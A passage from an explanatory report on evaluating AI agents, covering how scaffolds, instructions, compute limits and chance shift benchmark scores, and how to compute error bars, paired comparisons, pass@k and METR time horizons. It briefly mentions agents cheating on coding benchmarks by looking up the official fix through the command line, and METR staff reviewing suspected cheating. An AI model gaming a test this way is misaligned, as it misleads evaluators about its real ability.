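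Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95) and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval almost 0 to 0.58). The low estimate fits the HAL team's finding that the better scaffold for Online Mind2Web depended on the model's developer. But its interval is wide enough that the scaffolds might agree moderately well on how models rank.

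When models are about equally good, model variance is small and the models are hard to rank with any test. Low reliability therefore doesn't always mean that the scaffold is the cause or that the benchmark is bad. Hardy and colleagues also count each reasoning effort setting as a separate model, which may add near-duplicates. The figures describe HAL's models, which are mostly from 2025, and a new set of models would need new estimates.

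### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A model may do well on one benchmark for reasons that don't carry over to other kinds of work. Adding other benchmarks can correct for this in a way that adding tasks to the same benchmark can't. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 across HAL's nine. Their variance estimates imply that using three scaffolds on every benchmark would raise it to about 0.87.

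Such a test doesn't have to be expensive. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. When the team repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average, and the top model stayed the same in 83% of draws.

To check its estimates of model ability, the team compared them with rankings from four benchmarks it had not used to produce them. The estimates had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.79 with those rankings, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements over the plain average was statistically clear.

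The pooled result also depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models better than any other HAL benchmark. But its automatic grading scored at least one agent far too low. Hardy and colleagues stress that a ranking can be reliable without being valid.

### Why studies of scaffolds disagree

Two studies from the machine learning conference ICML 2026 seem to contradict each other. *How good is your harness?* separates the effects of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best scaffold improves the score about as much as choosing the best model. Vats and Golev, however, found that pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds.

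The two studies measure different things. *How good is your harness?* measures the gain from picking the best scaffold, which usually grows with the number of scaffolds to choose from. Vats and Golev compared three established open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. They also had only 50 tasks, so a gap of eight points is four tasks, and the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

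A study's choice of models and scaffolds can determine how much of the score it attributes to each. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard and built three scaffolds designed to be very different. The improved scaffold compressed old context and retried failed tool calls, which the minimal one did not. The full scaffold also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The researchers ran each combination of model and scaffold twice on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

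| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues chose similar models and dissimilar scaffolds, so this ratio is unlikely to hold generally, and they don't claim that it does. But the experiment shows that a scaffold can matter more than the choice among closely matched models.

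Its evidence about rankings is weaker. The order of two models reversed in six of the nine possible comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one run out of 200.

A larger experiment can show how the selection changes the answer. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on the same 274 ordinary office and software tasks, including work with files and records. Programs scored the finished work out of 100, with partial credit. From the published scores, one can calculate each model's average over the scaffolds and each scaffold's average over the models, then compare the gap between the best and worst models with the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

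| Selection from the same results | Gap between best and worst model | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models, all seven scaffolds | 17.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Without Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B | 4.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Also without the Nanobot scaffold | 5.2 points | 1.4 points |

The choice of model affects scores much more than the choice of scaffold when every model is included. The effects are about equal when the two weakest models are excluded, but the model clearly matters more again when one poor scaffold is also excluded. Each result is correct for its own selection, so a general claim that the scaffold matters as much as the model means little without a list of the models and scaffolds compared.

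Average scores can also hide how poorly a scaffold works with a particular model. Kimi-K3 scored 69.5 in OpenCode and only 60.0 in Claude Code, although the two scaffolds' averages over the eight stronger models differ by less than two points. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Six of the seven scaffolds produced the highest score for at least one model, but each model and scaffold pairing was run only once per task, so some of these top scores may be due to chance.

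*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a much smaller scaffold effect. It tested GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

The model matters more than these percentages may suggest. The outcome of a single run depends mostly on chance and how hard the task is, but both tend to average out in a comparison over hundreds of shared tasks. If about half of all runs succeed, the model's 2.7% of the variance corresponds to models typically differing from the average by about eight percentage points. The scaffold's 0.3% corresponds to about three points. One model, Inkling, was an exception, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two.

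### One model's scores on SWE-bench Pro

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four scores on SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

| Scaffold | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models | 45.9% |
| Terminus-2, run by CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's own reported result | 51.6% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% |

On the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues cite, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the SEAL scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. Opus 4.5's own highest and lowest scores are 9.5 points apart, almost twice that range.

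The scaffold may not explain the whole gap, because different organisations produced these scores and their test conditions may have differed in other ways. CAIS warns, for instance, that agents can look up the official fix through the command line unless the evaluator prevents it.

It is also unclear how much models gain from their developers' own scaffolds. CAIS found that OpenAI's models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but the gap was 25% for GPT-5 and only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about the software that runs AI models for users, found no gain for two more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code.

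SWE-Serve used 53 tasks with three runs per scaffold, so its smaller gap could easily be chance. Newer models may depend less on familiar tools, at least for programming. But this is not a general rule, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in Claude Code than in Codex on PolyWorkBench.

Some scaffold comparisons also give one competitor an unfair advantage. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with three models on 350 tasks, three times each. An automatic method for improving scaffolds raised one scaffold's scores with all three models, but it used feedback from the same tasks that produced the final scores. The paper therefore warns against treating the gain as evidence of a better scaffold.

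### Larger differences in cost than in success

Scaffolds with similar success rates often differ widely in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev's three scaffolds differed by up to 40 times in tokens used per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold.

Token use can vary so much partly because a simple scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, a run with twice as many steps makes the model read roughly four times as many tokens. Failed runs also raise the cost per solved task, and they are often long. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model typically wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much text in a failed run as in a successful one.

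In Harness-Bench, the five best scaffolds had almost the same average score, from 65.3 to 66.3, but their average cost per task ranged from $0.15 to $0.24. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks.

These findings support part of each view. For established coding scaffolds, the fixed-scaffold approach often shows reasonably well which model solves more tasks, but it is a poor guide to what the work will cost in a different scaffold.

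### Instructions, time and chance

The scaffold is only one part of the setup. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) kept the basic loop of actions the same and varied five other things. Their agent had to find a published specialist model, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images, and write code to use it. For most tasks, the score was the share of the gap between the language model's unaided result and the specialist's result that the agent closed.

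The experiment used a full factorial design, testing every combination of four levels of information, three of reasoning, four of verification, three time limits and three models. Each of the 432 configurations ran five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs. Further experiments with other models, tools and tasks brought the total to 18,240.

A full factorial design can reveal interactions, such as extra time helping a large model but harming a small one. Researchers could not detect this if they varied only the time limit.

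The table gives the size of each setting's effect on the three tasks where the specialist model does better than the language model. The size is the difference between the highest and lowest averages across the setting's levels, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs.

| Setting | Levels | DNA task | Galaxy task | RNA task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | From no extra help to a full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
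| Model | Small, medium or large Qwen3.5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None, discarded after each step, or kept | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | From no request to a strict instruction to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on every task. Agents with more information also cost less, finished sooner and predicted their own scores more accurately. As with the scaffold studies, the ranking of factors depends on how widely each one was varied. The information ranged from none to a complete recipe for the task, while the three models came from one family. Including a much weaker model or giving a less complete recipe could change the ranking.

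When the team repeated the experiment with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the ranking of the settings changed, and the time limit had the largest effect, ahead of information. An evaluator can't assume that the settings that matter most for one model matter most for another.

More time made the small and medium Qwen models more likely to finish but lowered their average score, whereas the large model improved on both counts. Unfinished runs receive no score, so part of the drop could come from extra time letting more weak attempts into the average. But the pattern largely remained when Wiedmann and colleagues looked only at configurations that finished under every time limit. They suggest that an agent without enough ability or information uses the extra time to continue with a bad approach.

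Chance also affected whether the agent finished. In 42% of configurations, it finished in some of the five runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on the RNA task. An evaluator who ran each configuration only once could mistake this variation for an effect of the settings.

A setup can also make a model perform far worse than it would alone. On the astronomy questions, the language model alone answered 96.7% correctly and the specialist model 67.1%. The agent should not have used the specialist, but it did in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Someone who saw only the agent's score would badly underestimate how well the language model could answer these questions.

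In an experiment with two models, asking the agent to check its work hardly changed how often it did so. The share of runs that checked answers against reference data rose from 19% with no request to 22% with the strictest instruction. Giving the agent a tool that scored its current answer roughly tripled that share and raised scores on every task. The tool used the correct solutions, which a real user would not have, so the gain is larger than an ordinary checking tool would bring. The result still suggests that evaluators can't make up for a missing tool by adding a sentence to the prompt.

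### Memory, processors and time limits

Computing resources can affect an agent's score even when the model, scaffold and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. The strictest level gave each container exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends and stopped any container that exceeded those amounts. The score was six percentage points higher at the most generous level, which had no limit.

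Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost four points while the infrastructure error rate fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources now also let the agent use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

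The memory limit can therefore favour some models over others. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a standard set of Python packages and, under a strict limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models stay within the limit by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions. Both approaches can work on a machine with more memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory, across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. Its staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it is busy, though they did not measure this.

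Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the evaluators used matching, documented computing resources. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where moderate changes in resources moved scores by just under two points. The rule is less useful for benchmarks with lighter or heavier computing needs.

Evaluators can choose a limit by measuring where it stops affecting the score. Terminal-Bench's developers did this for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing settings that did not change the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Because the old and new limits could produce different scores, the developers require new runs for any comparison with version 4.0.

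Even with a generous time limit, models can differ in how many tokens they use and which limits they hit. In the version 4.0 results, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks and exceeded its output limit on others. The developers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, and they note it might have helped.

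## Error bars for single answers and for repeated agent runs

Evaluators can use the same statistical formulas for models and agents, but agent tests fit the assumptions behind them less well. Agent benchmarks usually have fewer tasks, many of the tasks share a code project or website, and an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Having fewer tasks is enough to make the error bars much wider. A model that answers 60% of 5,000 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.4 percentage points, while an agent that solves 60% of 50 tasks, with one run each, has an interval of ±13.6 points.

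### The standard error of a score

The formulas come from ordinary statistics, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to apply them to language models. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The score on the sample will differ somewhat from the score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For *n* independent questions:

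standard error = √(variance of the question scores / *n*)

If each question scores 0 or 1 and the average is *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The 95% confidence interval covers 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 60% on 50 tasks:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 points

95% interval = 60% ± 1.96 × 6.9 = 60% ± 13.6 points

Because of the square root, an evaluator needs four times as many tasks to halve the interval. The factor 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve.

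### Benchmarks with few tasks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small to rely on the central limit theorem. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions, using success rates they had chosen, so they could check how often an interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

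The usual formula fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. An agent that solves all 50 tasks gets a standard error of zero, as if its next failure were impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval contains every true success rate *p* that satisfies:

|score − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error here depends on the possible true success rate rather than the observed score, so it doesn't fall to zero when the agent solves every task.

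| Tasks solved | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 46.4% to 73.6% | 46.2% to 72.4% |
| 48 of 50 | 90.6% to 101.4% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After the test, a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures describes how plausible each rate is. The interval covers the middle 95% of this distribution. For 50 successes out of 50, the interval runs from 93.0% to just under 100%.

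The choice of method for calculating error bars hardly matters for a middling score on 50 tasks. It matters more for the leading agents on a benchmark where scores are close to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to give an exact benchmark size above which the usual formula is safe. They argue that evaluators don't need one, because the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large benchmarks.

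### Questions and tasks with a common source

All these simple intervals assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller therefore recommends a clustered standard error:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + *S* / *n*²)

SE is the ordinary standard error. To calculate *S*, the evaluator takes each ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, multiplies their scores' differences from the average score, and adds up the products. If answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, *S* is positive and the standard error grows. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, and almost doubled it on MGSM, which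 contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages.

Agent tasks also come in clusters. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its 500 tasks from 12 code projects. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how this clustering affects the precision of scores, using 129 public submissions. With 40 tasks chosen at random, scores typically varied by 7.1 points from one selection to another. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, they varied by 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave only as much precision as about 26 random ones.

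A standard approximation predicts this loss. If each source supplies *V* tasks and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (*V* − 1) × ρ)

For a typical SWE-bench submission, ρ was only 0.034, but with 20 tasks per project, clustering still widens the error bar by a factor of 1.28. Results on variations of the same school mathematics problem are far more correlated. In Qiu's test of a small mathematics model, the typical error was 9.2 points for 100 problems built from ten templates, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. An interval that ignored the templates contained the right score only about half the time.

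Clustered errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of clusters. When Qiu resampled whole code projects to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval contained the right score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Qiu proposes taking ρ from other agents' published results on the same benchmark. Using data from ten earlier submissions, this method predicted the typical loss of precision to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more projects. Data from three submissions worked nearly as well.

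### Variation between tasks and between runs

Repeated runs raise a related problem, since five runs on one task also form a cluster. To see how much they add, an evaluator can split the variance of the results into two parts. Between-task variance reflects differences in how often the agent solves each task. Within-task variance reflects differences between runs on the same task. With *n* tasks and *T* runs per task:

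standard error = √(between-task variance / *n* + within-task variance / (*n* × *T*))

At a score of 60%, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose that 0.14 of it lies between tasks and 0.10 within them. With five runs on each of 50 tasks:

standard error = √(0.14 / 50 + 0.10 / 250) = 0.057

The interval narrows from ±13.6 to ±11.1 points. Even unlimited runs would narrow it only to ±10.4, because they can't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

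An evaluator who treats the 250 runs as independent would instead get ±6.1 points, an interval almost half as wide as it should be. Miller warns against this mistake.

Whether the error bar should include the between-task part depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items. They ask evaluators to say which one they mean. The error bar for benchmark accuracy includes only the within-task part, because the tasks are fixed.

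| Runs per task | Interval for these 50 tasks | Interval for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.8 points | ±13.6 points |
| 5 | ±3.9 points | ±11.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±10.4 points |

Two agents may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that one is better at such tasks in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that this happened with some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond. Most leaderboard readers want to know how agents would perform on similar tasks, so the wider interval is usually more relevant.

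Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, a method common in other fields, on 22 language models using GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The method estimates the log-odds of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. It gave scores similar to a plain average but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

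The method can also show how results differ when average scores are similar. The models tested averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. The word problems about small tables varied more in difficulty than the questions about logical fallacies, but the models answered each one more consistently.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, although the method offers some ways to check them. Keller and colleagues tested no agents, but Hardy and colleagues applied a model of this type to agent runs and included a term for scaffolds. An interval based on one scaffold does not include the variation between scaffolds.

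Some of Miller's advice on reducing variance does not apply to agents. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, an evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer. An agent's success depends on a long series of actions, so no single probability can replace repeated runs.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce variance, and the reasoning applies to agents too. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies across questions, spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it.

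### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempted different tasks, or if only their overall scores are available, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE of A² + SE of B²)

When both attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends a paired comparison. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each task and calculates the standard error of those differences:

paired standard error = √(variance of the differences / *n*)

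Hard tasks tend to lower both agents' scores, so subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. This pairing helps more when the agents' scores are more strongly correlated across tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarises Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, pairing halves the variance of the difference without extra runs.

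When two agents each run once per task, a simple paired comparison called McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. Suppose A solves 30 of 50 tasks and B solves 25, with 22 solved by both. A alone solved eight tasks and B alone solved three. The other 39 tasks, which both solved or both failed, don't favour either agent. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to three about 23% of the time, so A's ten-percentage-point lead is weak evidence here. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of test for agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*.

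Power analysis asks before the test how large a difference it could detect. Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A / *T* + σ²_B / *T*) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance between tasks in the true difference between the agents. The terms σ²_A and σ²_B are the within-task variances, whose contribution shrinks as the number of runs *T* grows. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agents are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, even if repeated answers to the same question don't vary.

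Few agent benchmarks have that many tasks. The next table shows the smallest detectable difference on 50 tasks, calculated by rearranging the formula. Both agents have the variances from the earlier example, 0.14 between tasks and 0.10 within them. The correlation is between the two agents' true success rates on each task.

| Correlation between agents | One run per task | Five runs per task | Unlimited runs |
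|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 points | 17 points | 15 points |
| 0.9 | 19 points | 10 points | 7 points |

Repeated runs help most when the agents being compared are very similar, as two versions of the same product may be. Most of the variation between tasks then cancels out in the comparison, leaving mainly chance differences between runs. Five runs narrow the interval around a single score by only 18%, but for two very similar agents they nearly halve the smallest difference the test can detect. To detect a five-point difference at a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator would still need about 565 tasks with five runs each.

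### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing a further statistic, the intraclass correlation coefficient or ICC, which is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

In the earlier example, this ratio is 0.14 / 0.24 = 0.58. A value near 1 means the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the others. A value near 0 means the agent's chance of success is about the same on every task. Mustahsan and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.50 poor.

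They ran agents on GAIA, whose tasks have three levels of difficulty, and on a sample from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy and ICC figures for two models with web search.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
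| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's level 3 results varied more than twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from them that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. GPT-5 has the higher ICC because it succeeded much more often on some tasks than on others, which increased its between-task variance even more than its run-to-run variance. GPT-4o failed almost every task, so neither variance could be large.

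The within-task variance is therefore a better measure of an agent's steadiness than the ICC. The outcome consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use equals 1 minus four times this variance. The ICC is more useful for planning a test, since it indicates how much repeated runs can narrow the interval.

It is hard to defend the paper's rule that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. Whether that 14-point lead is real depends on the error bar of the paired difference, which can be narrow even when the ICC falls.

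Mustahsan and colleagues also advise on how many runs to use. Their ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on the simpler tasks and about 32 on GAIA's hardest level. For GPT-4o on that level, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Much of this drop comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the task averages as the between-task variance. With only a few runs, chance differences between runs inflate that variance considerably. Subtracting the within-task variance divided by the number of runs, *T*, would remove most of the drop, so 32 runs are probably more than an evaluator needs.

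The paper's other recommendation, to add tasks before adding runs, suits evaluators who mainly want an accurate score. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 400 runs spread evenly over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread evenly over ten tasks. With the variance ratio from the earlier example, the standard error is still 66% lower.

The FRAMES experiment used 50 of the benchmark's 824 questions to save money, and ran each one 64 times. This suited its aim of studying run-to-run variation, but the interval around GPT-5's score was ±8.5 points. Spreading the same 3,200 runs over 800 questions would have narrowed it to about ±2.3 points.

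One of the paper's formulas contains the pooling mistake that Miller warns about. It would give an interval of ±2.4 points for GPT-5 on GAIA's hardest level. The published interval is ±16 points, so the team evidently used a different calculation. Readers who copy the formula will get error bars that are far too narrow.

### At least one success or success every time

Two measures describe what happens when a user runs an agent several times, which an average success rate does not show. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test five solutions and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which matters for a customer service agent that has to handle the same request correctly every time.

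If an agent has a 70% chance of success in each run and the runs are independent:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%

pass^5 = 0.7⁵ = 17%

The same agent can therefore look almost perfect or very unreliable. The two measures can't be compared with each other or with a single-run score, and both are hard to interpret if the report omits *k*.

These calculations also assume a 70% chance on every task. If the agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, both measures are 70%. Real agents fall between these extremes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

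If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed group, its average across all tasks was also 50%. Putting that average into the formulas would give a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, but calculating task by task gives 66% and 34%. Evaluators therefore can't derive either measure from the overall score and have to run each task several times.

Evaluators estimating pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs, should preferably make more than *k* runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs on a task. Raising its observed success rate of 75% to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 24%, but this method overestimates on average. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five runs, drawn from the eight, that contain only successes. Here that is 6 of 56 sets, or 11%.

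Error bars for these measures are less well developed. In Qiu's experiment with mathematics problems, a correction for shared templates worked well for the average success rate. For pass@16, however, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

### Intervals for METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons need a more elaborate method, because the result is a length of task and not an average score. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing several people. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

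log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the curve predicts that the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. An agent may perform similarly on tasks from the same family, such as variants of one problem, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, calculates error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. A program draws task families at random from the real set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. It fits the curve to this new data set and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. The method therefore accounts for both related tasks and repeated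 runs.

Error bars cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the test. When an agent solves most of the tasks, few remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

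The intervals also omit the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of these times are values from experts, used where METR had no valid measurement. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more dependable than any single horizon.

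Nguyen and Fithian also question the shape of the curve. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Another critique, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's model leaves out how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Error bars don't reflect these problems because their calculation assumes that the curve has the right form.

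METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks take a lot of work to supply. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a task that took each of them 25 hours would take 100 hours of skilled work for one data point.

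AI can't yet take over the work of designing evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The November report also includes more open-ended tasks, which avoid the limits of automatic grading but require people to judge the results.

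### Whether repeated runs are worth the cost

Running each task five times costs five times as much as running it once, and in the worked example it narrows the interval only from ±13.6 to ±11.1 points. This is a strong objection to repeated runs when unused tasks are available, because the same 250 runs on 250 different tasks would give ±6.1 points.

Once the evaluator has used every task, the choice is between more runs and building new tasks. Survey statisticians have a rule for this kind of decision. If *c* is the cost of preparing a task divided by the cost of one run, the most economical number of runs per task is:

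*T* = √(*c* × within-task variance / between-task variance)

Suppose a new task costs $500 to prepare and a run costs $5, so *c* is 100. With the variances from the earlier example, *T* is √(100 × 0.10 / 0.14), or about eight. If runs cost $100 each, *T* falls to about two. Repeated runs are therefore good value when tasks are expensive to prepare and runs are cheap, but poor value when a run costs almost as much as a new task.

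Repeated runs take staff time as well as money. METR makes six runs per task, or about 1,000 per agent. In theory these take a day, but they typically take one to two weeks because staff have to repair faults, restart runs and review suspected cheating. When an agent is expensive, researchers may also settle for fewer runs. Mustahsan and colleagues cut the number from 64 to 8 for a research agent based on o4-mini.

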